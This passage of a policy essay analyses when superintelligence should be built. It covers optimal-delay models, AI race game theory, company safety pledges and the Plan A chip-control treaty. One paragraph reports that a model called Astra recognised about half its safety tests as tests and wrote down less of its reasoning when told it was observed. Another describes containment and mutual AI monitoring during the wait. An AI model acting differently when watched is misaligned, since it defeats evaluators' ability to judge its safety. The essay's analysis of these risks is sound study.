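Research that is too slow to justify any wait in the first column can justify waiting more than a century in the last. The choice of whom to count matters much less when research is fast.

At today's rate, 1.9 billion people would die during the extra 30 years in the 10% row. Waiting would lower the chance of extinction at launch from 20% to 1%, which in a world of eight billion saves about 1.5 billion lives on average. Waiting would be a poor exchange, or at best an even one, if only those deaths mattered, but an excellent one if people also count the generations that would never exist after an extinction.

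A 2021 model by Damon Binder has the same structure. Bostrom summarises it as a trade-off between the background risk that builds up during a wait and the one-off risk of the transition to superintelligence. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional increase in the chance of success equals the yearly background risk. In the 39-year case, the chance of success at launch is about 99% and is growing by about 0.1% a year, which matches the background risk.

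Bostrom defended the impersonal view in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He now describes the paper as showing that even very long delays in technological development can in theory be best if they reduce existential risk. The 2003 and 2026 papers are consistent because they assess delay for different groups of people.

The background hazard is hard to estimate. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, puts natural threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at about one chance in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year. He guesses that the risk from superintelligence started at 50% and that each year of alignment research lowers it by one percentage point. If natural threats were the only other danger, each year of delay would clearly be worth it until the problem was solved in about 50 years. But human-made dangers such as synthetic biology could be far larger,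 and during a longer wait humanity would face them without an aligned superintelligence. McAleese would speed up AI only if a year without it added more than about one percentage point of other existential risk. He calls his estimate of one point a year very uncertain, and it predates the recent acceleration.

Counting future generations may also matter less when the dangers are greatest. In *Summary*, Harris explains the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that preventing a catastrophe is worth more in a fairly safe world than in a very dangerous one. If every century carried a 20% chance of extinction, for example, humanity would last only about five centuries on average, so surviving this century would secure much less than an astronomically large future. This objection is weaker against waiting for an aligned superintelligence than against most other precautions, because an aligned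 superintelligence might reduce the later risks.

### What people want besides a long life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds the 2026 paper reckless. He objects that it measures how well people's lives go for them and mostly ignores what they want, including what they want for later generations. He doubts that many ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks no one should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that the paper never mentions consent.

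In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another critic says the calculation leaves out things that people value: they want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that the paper discusses concern for relatives. People who care about their grandchildren may prefer a later launch, but those who care about their elderly parents may prefer an earlier one, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. He concedes that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis he put off. He also says he wouldn't endorse the narrow view all things considered, and offers it as one component of a more plausible view.

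His reply about relatives is reasonable, but it covers only relatives who are already alive. A modest concern for relatives not yet born is enough to change the answer. In his first model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, launching after 9.4 years is best for existing people, who can then expect to live another 910 years on average. If they waited about 20 years, they could expect about 820 years, a tenth less, but the chance of extinction at launch would fall from 19% to 6%. People who would make that sacrifice for their descendants should prefer a delay of two decades, even if they care far more about themselves.

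### A bad pause can be worse than none

These calculations all assume that somebody can choose the date and that waiting has no side effects. Bostrom thinks neither is true, and says that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. A pause that came too early might seem pointless in hindsight and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. A badly drafted one might add paperwork without making AI safer, or push the work into secret projects and less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could move AI from civilian companies into the military, where fewer outsiders would see it.

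Some of the harm might appear only when the pause ended. If chips and algorithms kept improving while nobody trained larger models, developers could then make a sudden leap, with no experience of the systems in between. In the simplified rule, *p* would have risen during the wait. A long pause might also never end, because the people with power over the launch may always be neither very old nor very ill, and so have a personal reason to wait a few more decades. Strict worldwide enforcement makes this more likely, because development couldn't continue anywhere else. Bostrom also fears that the enforcers could drift towards totalitarianism.

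These possibilities are plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are, so they can't be subtracted from the benefits of a delay. Several depend on how governments design the pause. For example, an agreement that also limited chips and research would make the later leap smaller.

Bostrom finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This pause needs no new regulator or treaty, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Bostrom puts the present lead at a few months, so the pause can't last long.

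## Could a less careful developer get there first?

A competitor that catches up could also stop and wait. Whether it does depends on what it believes and what it cares about. A developer that wrongly thinks its system is safe might stop if it saw better evidence. One that knows its system may be unsafe, but thinks losing to a rival would be worse, might stop if it had a believable promise that the rival would wait. One that doesn't mind the danger, or expects other people to suffer most of it, would stop only if it lacked the chips or faced heavy penalties.

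### Honest mistakes

Suppose that ten companies can build superintelligence, that all of them care only about the common good, and that building it now would be a disaster. Each company judges the evidence independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that its system is safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that somebody builds. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the general formula for *N* developers who each have a chance *p* of making the mistake:

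*chance that somebody builds = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

With two developers the chance is 19%, and with twenty it is 88%. None of them has to be selfish. The group's average judgement may be sound, but its most optimistic member decides for everyone. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin did, thinking a few could do little harm, and their descendants became a major pest.

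During a long wait, developers would make this judgement repeatedly. Suppose each has the same independent chance every year of wrongly deciding to build. For at least a 50% chance that nobody builds within 20 years, that yearly chance can be at most 3.4% with one developer, 1.1% with three and 0.35% with ten. A delay of decades is therefore much easier to sustain when few developers could end it.

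Real developers' judgments are correlated, because they read the same research, run similar tests and hire each other's staff. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance that somebody builds would be 10%, rather than the 65% for independent judgments. But they don't all agree. Garriga-Alonso already thinks that present methods will be enough, and a company run by people who share his view could build in good faith and might be right about the methods.

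Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, discount their own optimism or leave the decision to the group. A developer who is alone in thinking a system safe should ask why everybody else with similar evidence has declined to build it. Giving everyone a veto helps prevent the reckless delay from ending early, but it can also lengthen the safe delay. If ten parties must all approve a system that really is safe, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks it.

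*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without everyone's consent has often been beneficial, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their remedy. That objection is fair for most inventions, but it carries less weight for superintelligence, because nobody would have survived to record a unilateral act that killed everyone.

### Trading safety for speed

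*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of frightened developers, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

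A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. If the *n* teams know nobody's capability, including their own, the argument runs as follows:

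1. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*.
2. Winning, compared with letting an equally careful rival win, is worth *s* × *e*.
3. The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster.
4. The gain is *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ* and the cost is *ε*/*n*. They are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*).

If that formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. *μ* represents how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When *μ* is 1 and two teams are bitter enemies, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

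The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for three states of knowledge, with *μ* set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when cutting precautions would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting them. If all capabilities are public, a leader who is 0.1 ahead of a bitter enemy chooses a safety level of only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. When skill matters more, public knowledge can be much more dangerous than private knowledge. With two bitter enemies and *μ* set to 4, the chance of disaster is 8% if each team knows only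 its own capability and 23% if everything is public. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but if skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, it reduces the danger because a weak and desperate team is less likely to win.

People behave somewhat like these teams. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* describes a game in which a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, at the risk of a setback. A taste for risk didn't fully explain the unsafe choices, which also depended on how players had begun, what their opponents did and whether they feared falling behind. But only the player who took the risk could suffer the setback, so the game can't show how people would treat a danger that threatens everyone.

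The 2013 model also doesn't represent the passage of time. Each team chooses once and can't respond to what the others do, so the model can't show how long the race would last or under what conditions every team would stop. Economists took up both questions in 2026.

### How fast a race goes

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the model of risk ceilings to three racing companies. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, reaching AI that dominates top experts would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1% instead of 75%.

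The three companies race because each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates for all of them, and because each wants the commercial prize for arriving first. In the model, one more month of delay at racing speed would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the uncounted danger would justify giving up a reduction of only 0.0075, so the prize has to account for the rest. Gan didn't measure how strongly the prize motivates the companies, but chose a strength that made them race at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows what such a race implies, but it isn't independent evidence that companies are racing that fast.

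Slowing down to the common pace would take a drastic rule. Because compute keeps growing, halving the share that goes to capability research, from 50% to 25%, delays the end of the climb by only about four months. By Gan's formula, stretching the climb to 69 months would mean cutting that share to about 0.06%, for a delay of 51 months, or a little over four years. In this model, even companies that coordinated perfectly in their own financial interest would not create a gap of decades. Gan leaves out losses to everyone else, and counting them might justify waiting longer.

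More competitors make things worse in most of the new models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation, reported in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. A chief executive can therefore sincerely warn about the danger and ask for regulation while continuing to build.

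The models differ on what happens when one company slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down too if the company can credibly commit to slowing. In Gan's calibration, rivals only partly match the slowdown, and with a different kind of prize they might not slow down at all.

### When rivals are afraid too

A developer who fears a rival may also fear the technology. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei agreed that such a pause would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

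*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms for which continued development brings a growing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm that stops cannot restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition leads them to develop further than a monopolist would, but only up to a definite point. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

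If news that one firm has stopped reaches its rival slowly, the firm that stops first falls behind while the rival keeps advancing and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster. Distrust can also lead to disaster. Each firm may suspect that the other is a type that never stops, which is a fair description of an indifferent developer, and if trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, faster news doesn't always help, because each firm is then tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

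This result is consistent with the finding that information is dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and can't respond to later events. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn whether a rival has stopped, which gives each of them a reason to stop too. If inspectors could confirm a halt without revealing how advanced each project was, they would avoid much of the danger in the 2013 model.

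Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a constant speed, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium but keeping pace with safety research is, and in between both are possible. Two equally advanced firms earn more by keeping pace together than by racing together when

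*effective hazard > (1 − g) × growth in profits from racing together*

Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If racing together would raise each firm's profits by 40% a year and safety research moves half as fast as the firms can, the risk of disaster has to exceed 20% a year before they would hold back. These numbers are invented, but they show that profit alone might not stop a company from accepting a very high risk. The firms in the model lose only their future profits in a disaster, and an executive who also wanted to stay alive would stop at a lower risk. Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their strongest models for a while before release, as AI companies do now.

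States have a similar choice, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium can be in each state's own interest. In their model, a state can pause, which is safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe victory has a payoff of 1 and a catastrophe has a payoff of −*C*. To see the main result in a simplified version, suppose that two states are equally strong, that the loser gets nothing, and that a state that races always beats one that pauses.

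- **If the rival pauses,** racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C* and pausing is worth 0.5, an even chance of a safe victory. Pausing is better when *C* is above 2.3.
- **If the rival races,** racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C* and pausing is worth −0.15*C*. Racing is better however terrible the catastrophe would be, because pausing doesn't prevent it.

Two equal states that fear a catastrophe enough would therefore pause together but not alone. A state that is far behind would get nothing if both paused, so it would race for even a small chance of overtaking unless *C* is above 5.7. The front-runner might then pause from a position of strength while the weaker state races, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". A smaller prize for winning makes a joint pause easier, so an agreement to share the benefits might do as much to prevent a race as stronger warnings about the danger.

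Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls as evidence that fear of losing control is rising. Their paper is a preprint, and two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban. Public polls are also weak evidence of what governments would do. Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The Lowy Institute uses the term "suicide region" for the situation in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but fear each other more.

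Developers would also have less reason to cheat if safety rules delayed them only slightly. Gan's four-month delay from halving capability research is encouraging, because it is no longer than the shortest estimates of the American lead over China. But modest rules also leave much of the danger. If every company in that model had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. A company could easily obey such a rule, but a rule strict enough to reduce the risk to a few percent would give it far more reason to cheat.

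### What companies have done under pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic have made their safety commitments depend on what rivals do. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to restore its commitments.

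Such clauses are reasonable for a company that considers itself more careful than its rivals, because if it stopped while they continued, it might lose its influence without making the world safer. But when several companies adopt them, one mistaken or indifferent developer could release the others from their promises. OpenAI's clause at least gives a competitor some reason to keep its safeguards, because dropping them could lead OpenAI to do the same. Anthropic's condition is harder to meet as the race gets closer, which is when companies take the most risk in the other models.

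In 2026, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. It later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions were expensive, and they count against the idea that no company will slow down unless its rivals do.

The August pause was still very short compared with even the most optimistic estimates of how long the safety research would take. It also didn't settle whether the model was safe. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

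Other industries give little reason to expect more from voluntary restraint. Homeland Security Newswire cites Boeing, which hid the 737 Max's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading AI developers have adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence that these work in the long term. The White House Accord, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September, adds controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, although its audits might make each AI model safer.

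### How long would a rival need?

If only the front-runner's head start holds rivals back, the reckless delay is probably short. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leading country's developers halted, the rival would need about a year to reach the point where they had stopped. Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone with enough chips can run and modify, are about four months behind the frontier.

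Catching up might take longer than the present lead, partly because followers learn from the leader. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo thinks slowing the United States would also slow China, because Chinese progress largely relies on American progress. A follower that has to make its own discoveries, with fewer chips, should move more slowly than one that can copy.

The delay also depends on where the front-runner stops. Suppose superintelligence becomes feasible at the start of 2030 and the American companies stop just short of building it. A rival one year behind would build it in 2031. If the American companies stopped at the start of 2028 instead, the rival would reach their level in 2029. If it then progressed as fast as they had, it would still finish in 2031, and stopping earlier would add no delay. If it progressed half as fast, it would finish in 2033, and the reckless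 delay would be three years.

Limits on chip exports, which are part of Amodei's plan for pacing AI, could lengthen the delay by making it harder for a rival to train large models. But better algorithms weaken this effect. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with the best American ones and was reportedly trained with a fraction of the computing power.

Theft could shorten the delay more than anything else. A rival that stole the front-runner's finished model would have caught up, apart from the chips needed to run and improve it. A company that waits with a nearly finished superintelligence on its servers, as Bostrom's late pause requires, therefore has to protect it from theft throughout the wait.

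Publishing research lets followers catch up sooner, but it also removes part of the reason for racing. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, so companies have no reward for being first and slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. A government that wanted to preserve its lead would choose secrecy, even though secrecy gives domestic companies more reason to race each other.

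Automated research could also shorten the delay. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do. If AI let a rival work three times faster, a year of catching up would take four months. A front-runner that paused for a month would also lose more than a month's worth of progress to any competitor whose AI researchers kept working. Its head start would give it the least time around the feasibility date, which is when it would need that time most.

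If all the leading country's developers stopped and everyone else carried on, a less careful developer would probably build superintelligence several months to about three years after it became technically possible. The delay would be shorter if only one company stopped, because competitors in the same country may be just a few months behind. For the delay to last ten years, every developer able to catch up would have to choose to wait or be stopped.

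## How long could an international agreement hold everyone back?

Governments could make every developer wait if they jointly controlled the chips that all developers need. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes year by year how the United States and China could do this to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan, which it calls Plan A, and thinks it plausible enough to aim for, but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes co-author Thomas Larsen, who wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

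### Ten years under Plan A

The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to hold even if each would cheat when it could. It therefore centres on chips, which only a few factories can make. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes three steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. Both governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. The companies that design advanced AI chips and the factories that make them are all in the United States, China or countries close to one of them.
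2. They locate the chips that already exist. Most are in enormous data centres that are hard to conceal, and sales records lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips into licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can monitor what the other is doing. Engineers would need one to two years to get the monitoring technology ready.

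Each country would put its newest data centres where its rival could easily destroy them. American ones might be in Mongolia, for example, within reach of China. A government that broke the deal would lose the chips it hoped to use. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured chip destruction" in its answers to readers.

Companies would also have to publish their research methods, though not their finished models. Outside researchers could then look for dangers, and no company would gain much from a better algorithm, because its rivals could copy it immediately. The group intends to discourage algorithmic discoveries because it would rather have AI improve through additional chips, which inspectors can count.

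After a halt, development resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on AI capabilities. The existing companies still train and sell models, and both governments raise the ceiling at the same rate. Other countries accept the rules in return for access to the AIs and a share of the wealth the AIs create. In the mid-2030s the ceiling reaches the level of the top human experts, and the governments leave it there for several years.

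During that stop, people don't have to trust the AIs completely. The AIs work in data centres where guards search everyone who enters or leaves, and the connections are so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander accepts that these measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence, but they only have to contain AIs about as clever as the best humans while billions of them do tens of billions of years' worth of alignment research.

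Plan A sets a lower safety standard for giving AIs authority than for building superintelligence. Once people are very sure that the existing AIs are aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give those AIs the final say over decisions such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Political leaders still set policy, but none of them could start a nuclear war for no reason or wreck the deal. Building superintelligence requires stronger evidence, because a method that works on AIs at the top human level may fail on far more capable ones.

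In the scenario, superintelligence follows soon after the handover, but Alexander says this is only for the sake of the story. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he would give them that long, though the group hasn't endorsed his opinion. Waiting until 2100 would mean a gap of seventy years, with inspectors holding everyone back for the first ten and trusted AIs for the other sixty.

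Waiting would also do much less harm with such AIs than with today's technology. Rodriguez and Cox report that the economy would still roughly double every year during the slowdown. Alexander expects a cure for cancer by 2035 and thinks people will probably have conquered ageing by the time of the handover. By Bostrom's calculation, a longer delay would then be better, because fewer people would die while they waited. But no economy has ever come close to doubling every year, and if that growth didn't happen, leaders would face more pressure to raise the ceiling early.

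### Why not take fifty years?

The group gives three reasons for finishing within a decade or two. The deal might collapse, which would restart the race. A government that had hidden some chips might use them to catch up. Chips and algorithms might also improve until a university laboratory could train a dangerous AI, and then inspectors could no longer watch everyone able to train one.

Alexander adds a reason that isn't in the scenario's main text: a longer wait exposes humanity for longer to other dangers, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and political decay. He thinks this reason allows a slightly longer delay than the other three, but still "decades and not centuries".

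### Half a million hidden chips

In one branch of the scenario, China runs a covert AI project, hidden from the agreement's inspectors, with the computing power of about 500,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. At the start of 2029, the world in this scenario has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s, and roughly half of them do AI research. The covert project therefore has about 1/200 of the compute that open research had before the deal. One reader calculated that it would reach superintelligence around 2044, and asked why it needed more than ten years for work that the leading companies would have finished in about one.

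A simple calculation suggests that it would need less. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year, so that a chip can do three times as much useful work. After five years, each hidden chip does the work of 243, and the covert project has made up its 200-fold deficit. In general,

*years to catch up = ln(deficit) / ln(yearly gain in efficiency)*

The table gives the result for other rates of improvement. The last column assumes that inspectors miss 1.5% of the 200 million chips, the share Alexander mentions. That is 3 million chips, a deficit of only 33-fold.

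| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to catch up with 500,000 chips | With 3 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 3 | 2 |
| 3-fold | 5 | 3 |
| 2-fold | 8 | 5 |
| 1.7-fold | 10 | 7 |
| 1.5-fold | 13 | 9 |
| 1.3-fold | 20 | 13 |

The AI Futures Project expects more than a decade because it doesn't think efficiency would keep improving at the old pace. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, and a covert project would have few chips for them. One participant in the online discussion of the plan estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. The covert project could copy published research, but regulators would restrict that research and companies would have little reason to fund it. Open research would advance mainly by adding chips, which a covert project can't copy.

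The estimate therefore depends mainly on whether regulators can slow the improvement of algorithms. The 500,000 chips would need more than ten years only if efficiency grew by less than 1.7-fold a year. One of the plan's authors conceded on a podcast that publishing everything wouldn't slow progress enough alone, and that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

A critic in the discussion doubts that regulators could manage it. The critic imagines an Indian company publishing a paper that leaves out some details of a new technique. A small American agency, also handling complaints about biased models and harm to fish, spends months raising the matter with Indian officials. By then companies elsewhere have copied the technique, and nobody thinks the matter is worth a diplomatic crisis. The critic expects regulation to at most halve the rate of progress. A 3-fold gain would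 then take two years instead of one, and the covert project would catch up in slightly under ten years. If the original gains were 6-fold a year, it would catch up in six years.

But the same critic estimates that most of the covert project's chips would fail after about five years, and it would struggle to replace them. Foreign intelligence agencies would also get another chance to find it each year, and the AI Futures Project thinks somebody very likely would. It expects that by 2040 better monitoring and reliable lie detectors could rule out a covert project almost completely, and one author puts the chance of such lie detectors at about two in three under Plan A. If they worked, hidden chips would no longer be a reason to hurry.

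All of this assumes that the deal begins early enough. In Plan A, it starts about a year before AI fully automates software engineering. Plan A treats covert projects as a much greater concern if the deal starts later, presumably because a hidden project could then run automated researchers. By November 2026, the group thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The monitoring technology still needs one to two years of work, so governments may already be too late to start the deal when Plan A assumes they will.

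### When training becomes cheap

Falling costs would eventually make the agreement ineffective even if neither government cheated. Suppose, using invented figures, that training the first superintelligence would cost $10 billion and that inspectors lose track of who is training what once the cost falls to $100,000. That 100,000-fold fall would take about 10 years if better chips and algorithms together cut the cost 3-fold a year, 17 years at 2-fold a year and 28 years at 1.5-fold.

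One participant in the discussion estimated that hardware usually improves 100- to 1,000-fold a decade, and that software improves by the same amount. Together that is about 2.5- to 4-fold a year, which would bring the price down to $100,000 in 8 to 13 years. An agreement to monitor only large data centres would therefore be unlikely to last for decades. To last that long, it would also have to slow improvements in both chips and algorithms.

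Other critics fear a sudden discovery more than a gradual fall in cost. One thinks researchers who can share ideas freely will probably find a method that makes an AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that Plan A does too little to stop them. This critic would make spreading such knowledge a serious crime, as American law does with some military technology. The critic would also let only researchers with security clearance work on advanced AI, and would have the United States and China each keep officials constantly present in the other's laboratories.

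The group replied that Plan A already includes substantial efforts to slow algorithmic research. The group is open to stricter limits if governments are willing to impose them, but worries that a ban on sharing ideas would leave the public less able to judge whether an AI is safe. Another participant pointed out that secrecy wouldn't make the deal more stable. If both governments knew of a method that needed few chips, each could run it without the other noticing. The agreement would then last only while both were too frightened of superintelligence to build it, which is a much more demanding condition than agreeing to inspections.

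### How long have arms agreements lasted?

The deal could also end for ordinary political reasons. The group's main precedents are the START and New START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Together they lasted thirty years, according to the blogger hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, according to Astral Codex Ten.

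If an agreement has the same chance of collapsing every year, and agreements of its kind last *L* years on average, then

*chance that it lasts t years = e^(−t/L)*

| Average lifetime | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, like the Iran deal | 1% | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| 16 years, the average of the two cases | 54% | 29% | 15% | 4% |
| 30 years, like the START treaties | 72% | 51% | 37% | 19% |

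Two cases are far too few to establish an average, and the chance of collapse wouldn't stay constant, since it would jump after events like a change of government or an invasion. But the table gives some idea of why the group aims for ten years. A deal as durable as the START treaties would probably last ten years, but would have only about an even chance of lasting twenty.

New START, signed in 2010, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each and 700 delivery systems such as missiles and bombers. Tufts Now (2026) describes its inspections as among the most extensive ever negotiated. Joe Biden's administration extended the treaty by five years at the last minute, and the arms control specialist Ed Ifft warned that the two countries might waste the extra time. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but promised to keep to the limits, according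 to a discussion on The Trialogue. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a negotiated successor. That week, a Carnegie Endowment newsletter (2026) carried a report that the two countries were close to a deal to keep observing the limits.

The limits survived the loss of inspections for about three years. An AI agreement would be less likely to survive such a loss. With more than a thousand warheads each, neither country could gain much by secretly adding a few. A government that secretly resumed AI development might gain a decisive advantage within months, so its rival would have far less time to wait for inspections to resume. The political scientist Monica Duffy Toft told Tufts Now that without transparency each side must rely more on intelligence estimates and plan for the worst. In an AI race, planning for the worst would probably mean resuming development.

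Arms treaties also differ from Plan A in what each side gives up. Russia and the United States already had enough weapons to destroy each other, so an additional warhead was worth little to either. Governments that expect superintelligence to cure diseases and win wars would give up far more. But Plan A would let them have much of that benefit during the wait, a larger reward for staying in than any nuclear treaty offered. Each could also destroy the other's chips if the deal failed.

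### What happens after a collapse?

The length of the delay depends on how far everyone is from superintelligence when the agreement ends. For an agreement that takes effect at the feasibility date,

*reckless delay = time the agreement lasts + time somebody then needs to finish*

Under Plan A, the second part could be very short. Suppose the deal collapses in 2036, when the world has a vast number of chips and AIs as good as the top human experts. Somebody might then build superintelligence within a year, which would make the total delay six or seven years. Researcher Tom Davidson calls the additional chips "dry tinder". A participant in the online discussion noted that publishing all research would also multiply the number of developers. Today one or two companies might build superintelligence first, but by the time the deal collapses, dozens around the world might be able to build it.

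Another critic proposes that governments dismantle many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories depend on, then disperse the teams that know how to build them. The critic guesses that rebuilding all this and training frontier AI again would take 10 to 20 years. An agreement that lasted only six years could then delay superintelligence by 16 to 26 years, and governments would have time to negotiate a new agreement.

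China's attempt to build its own chipmaking machines suggests that 10 years is realistic. The most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. A participant cited press reports that China began working on one in about 2019, had a prototype in 2025 and hoped to produce working chips by 2028. That would be about nine years, even with help from former ASML engineers and with the rest of the world's chip industry still in business.

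The AI Futures Project replied that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main worry was that a small covert project would matter more in a world with few chips. A government with 100,000 hidden chips would have little advantage over rivals with millions of licensed chips, but it might have a large advantage over rivals with almost none.

In a less drastic version, governments restrict the supply of chips heavily and let algorithms keep improving slowly. A contributor from Lightcone, an organisation that helped to produce the scenario, thinks this would often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. One of the group's authors called this version one of about five plans that compete with Plan A. These numbers are also guesses, but they suggest that what governments restrict matters as much as how long the parties stay friendly.

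### An agreement with no end date

MIRI's researchers would stop AI development much earlier than Plan A does. In their draft agreement, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous AI research. People could keep using today's safe AI. The agreement would have no end date and would stay in force until AI development could proceed without risks such as human extinction.

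MIRI's agreement would restrict research, which would slow the fall in training costs that could defeat a deal about chips alone. But governments would have to police research as well as factories for as long as the agreement lasted. MIRI's team thinks the safety research could take decades, but based on the table above, an agreement like the START treaties would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving thirty years.

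Plan A and MIRI also differ on how to use the time. Plan A relies on AIs to solve alignment, while MIRI would prefer to make people more intelligent before anyone attempts superintelligence, hoping that they would understand the problem better and judge the danger more wisely. Supporters in the online discussion see this as the main use of the extra decades, and one suggested that today's researchers might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon.

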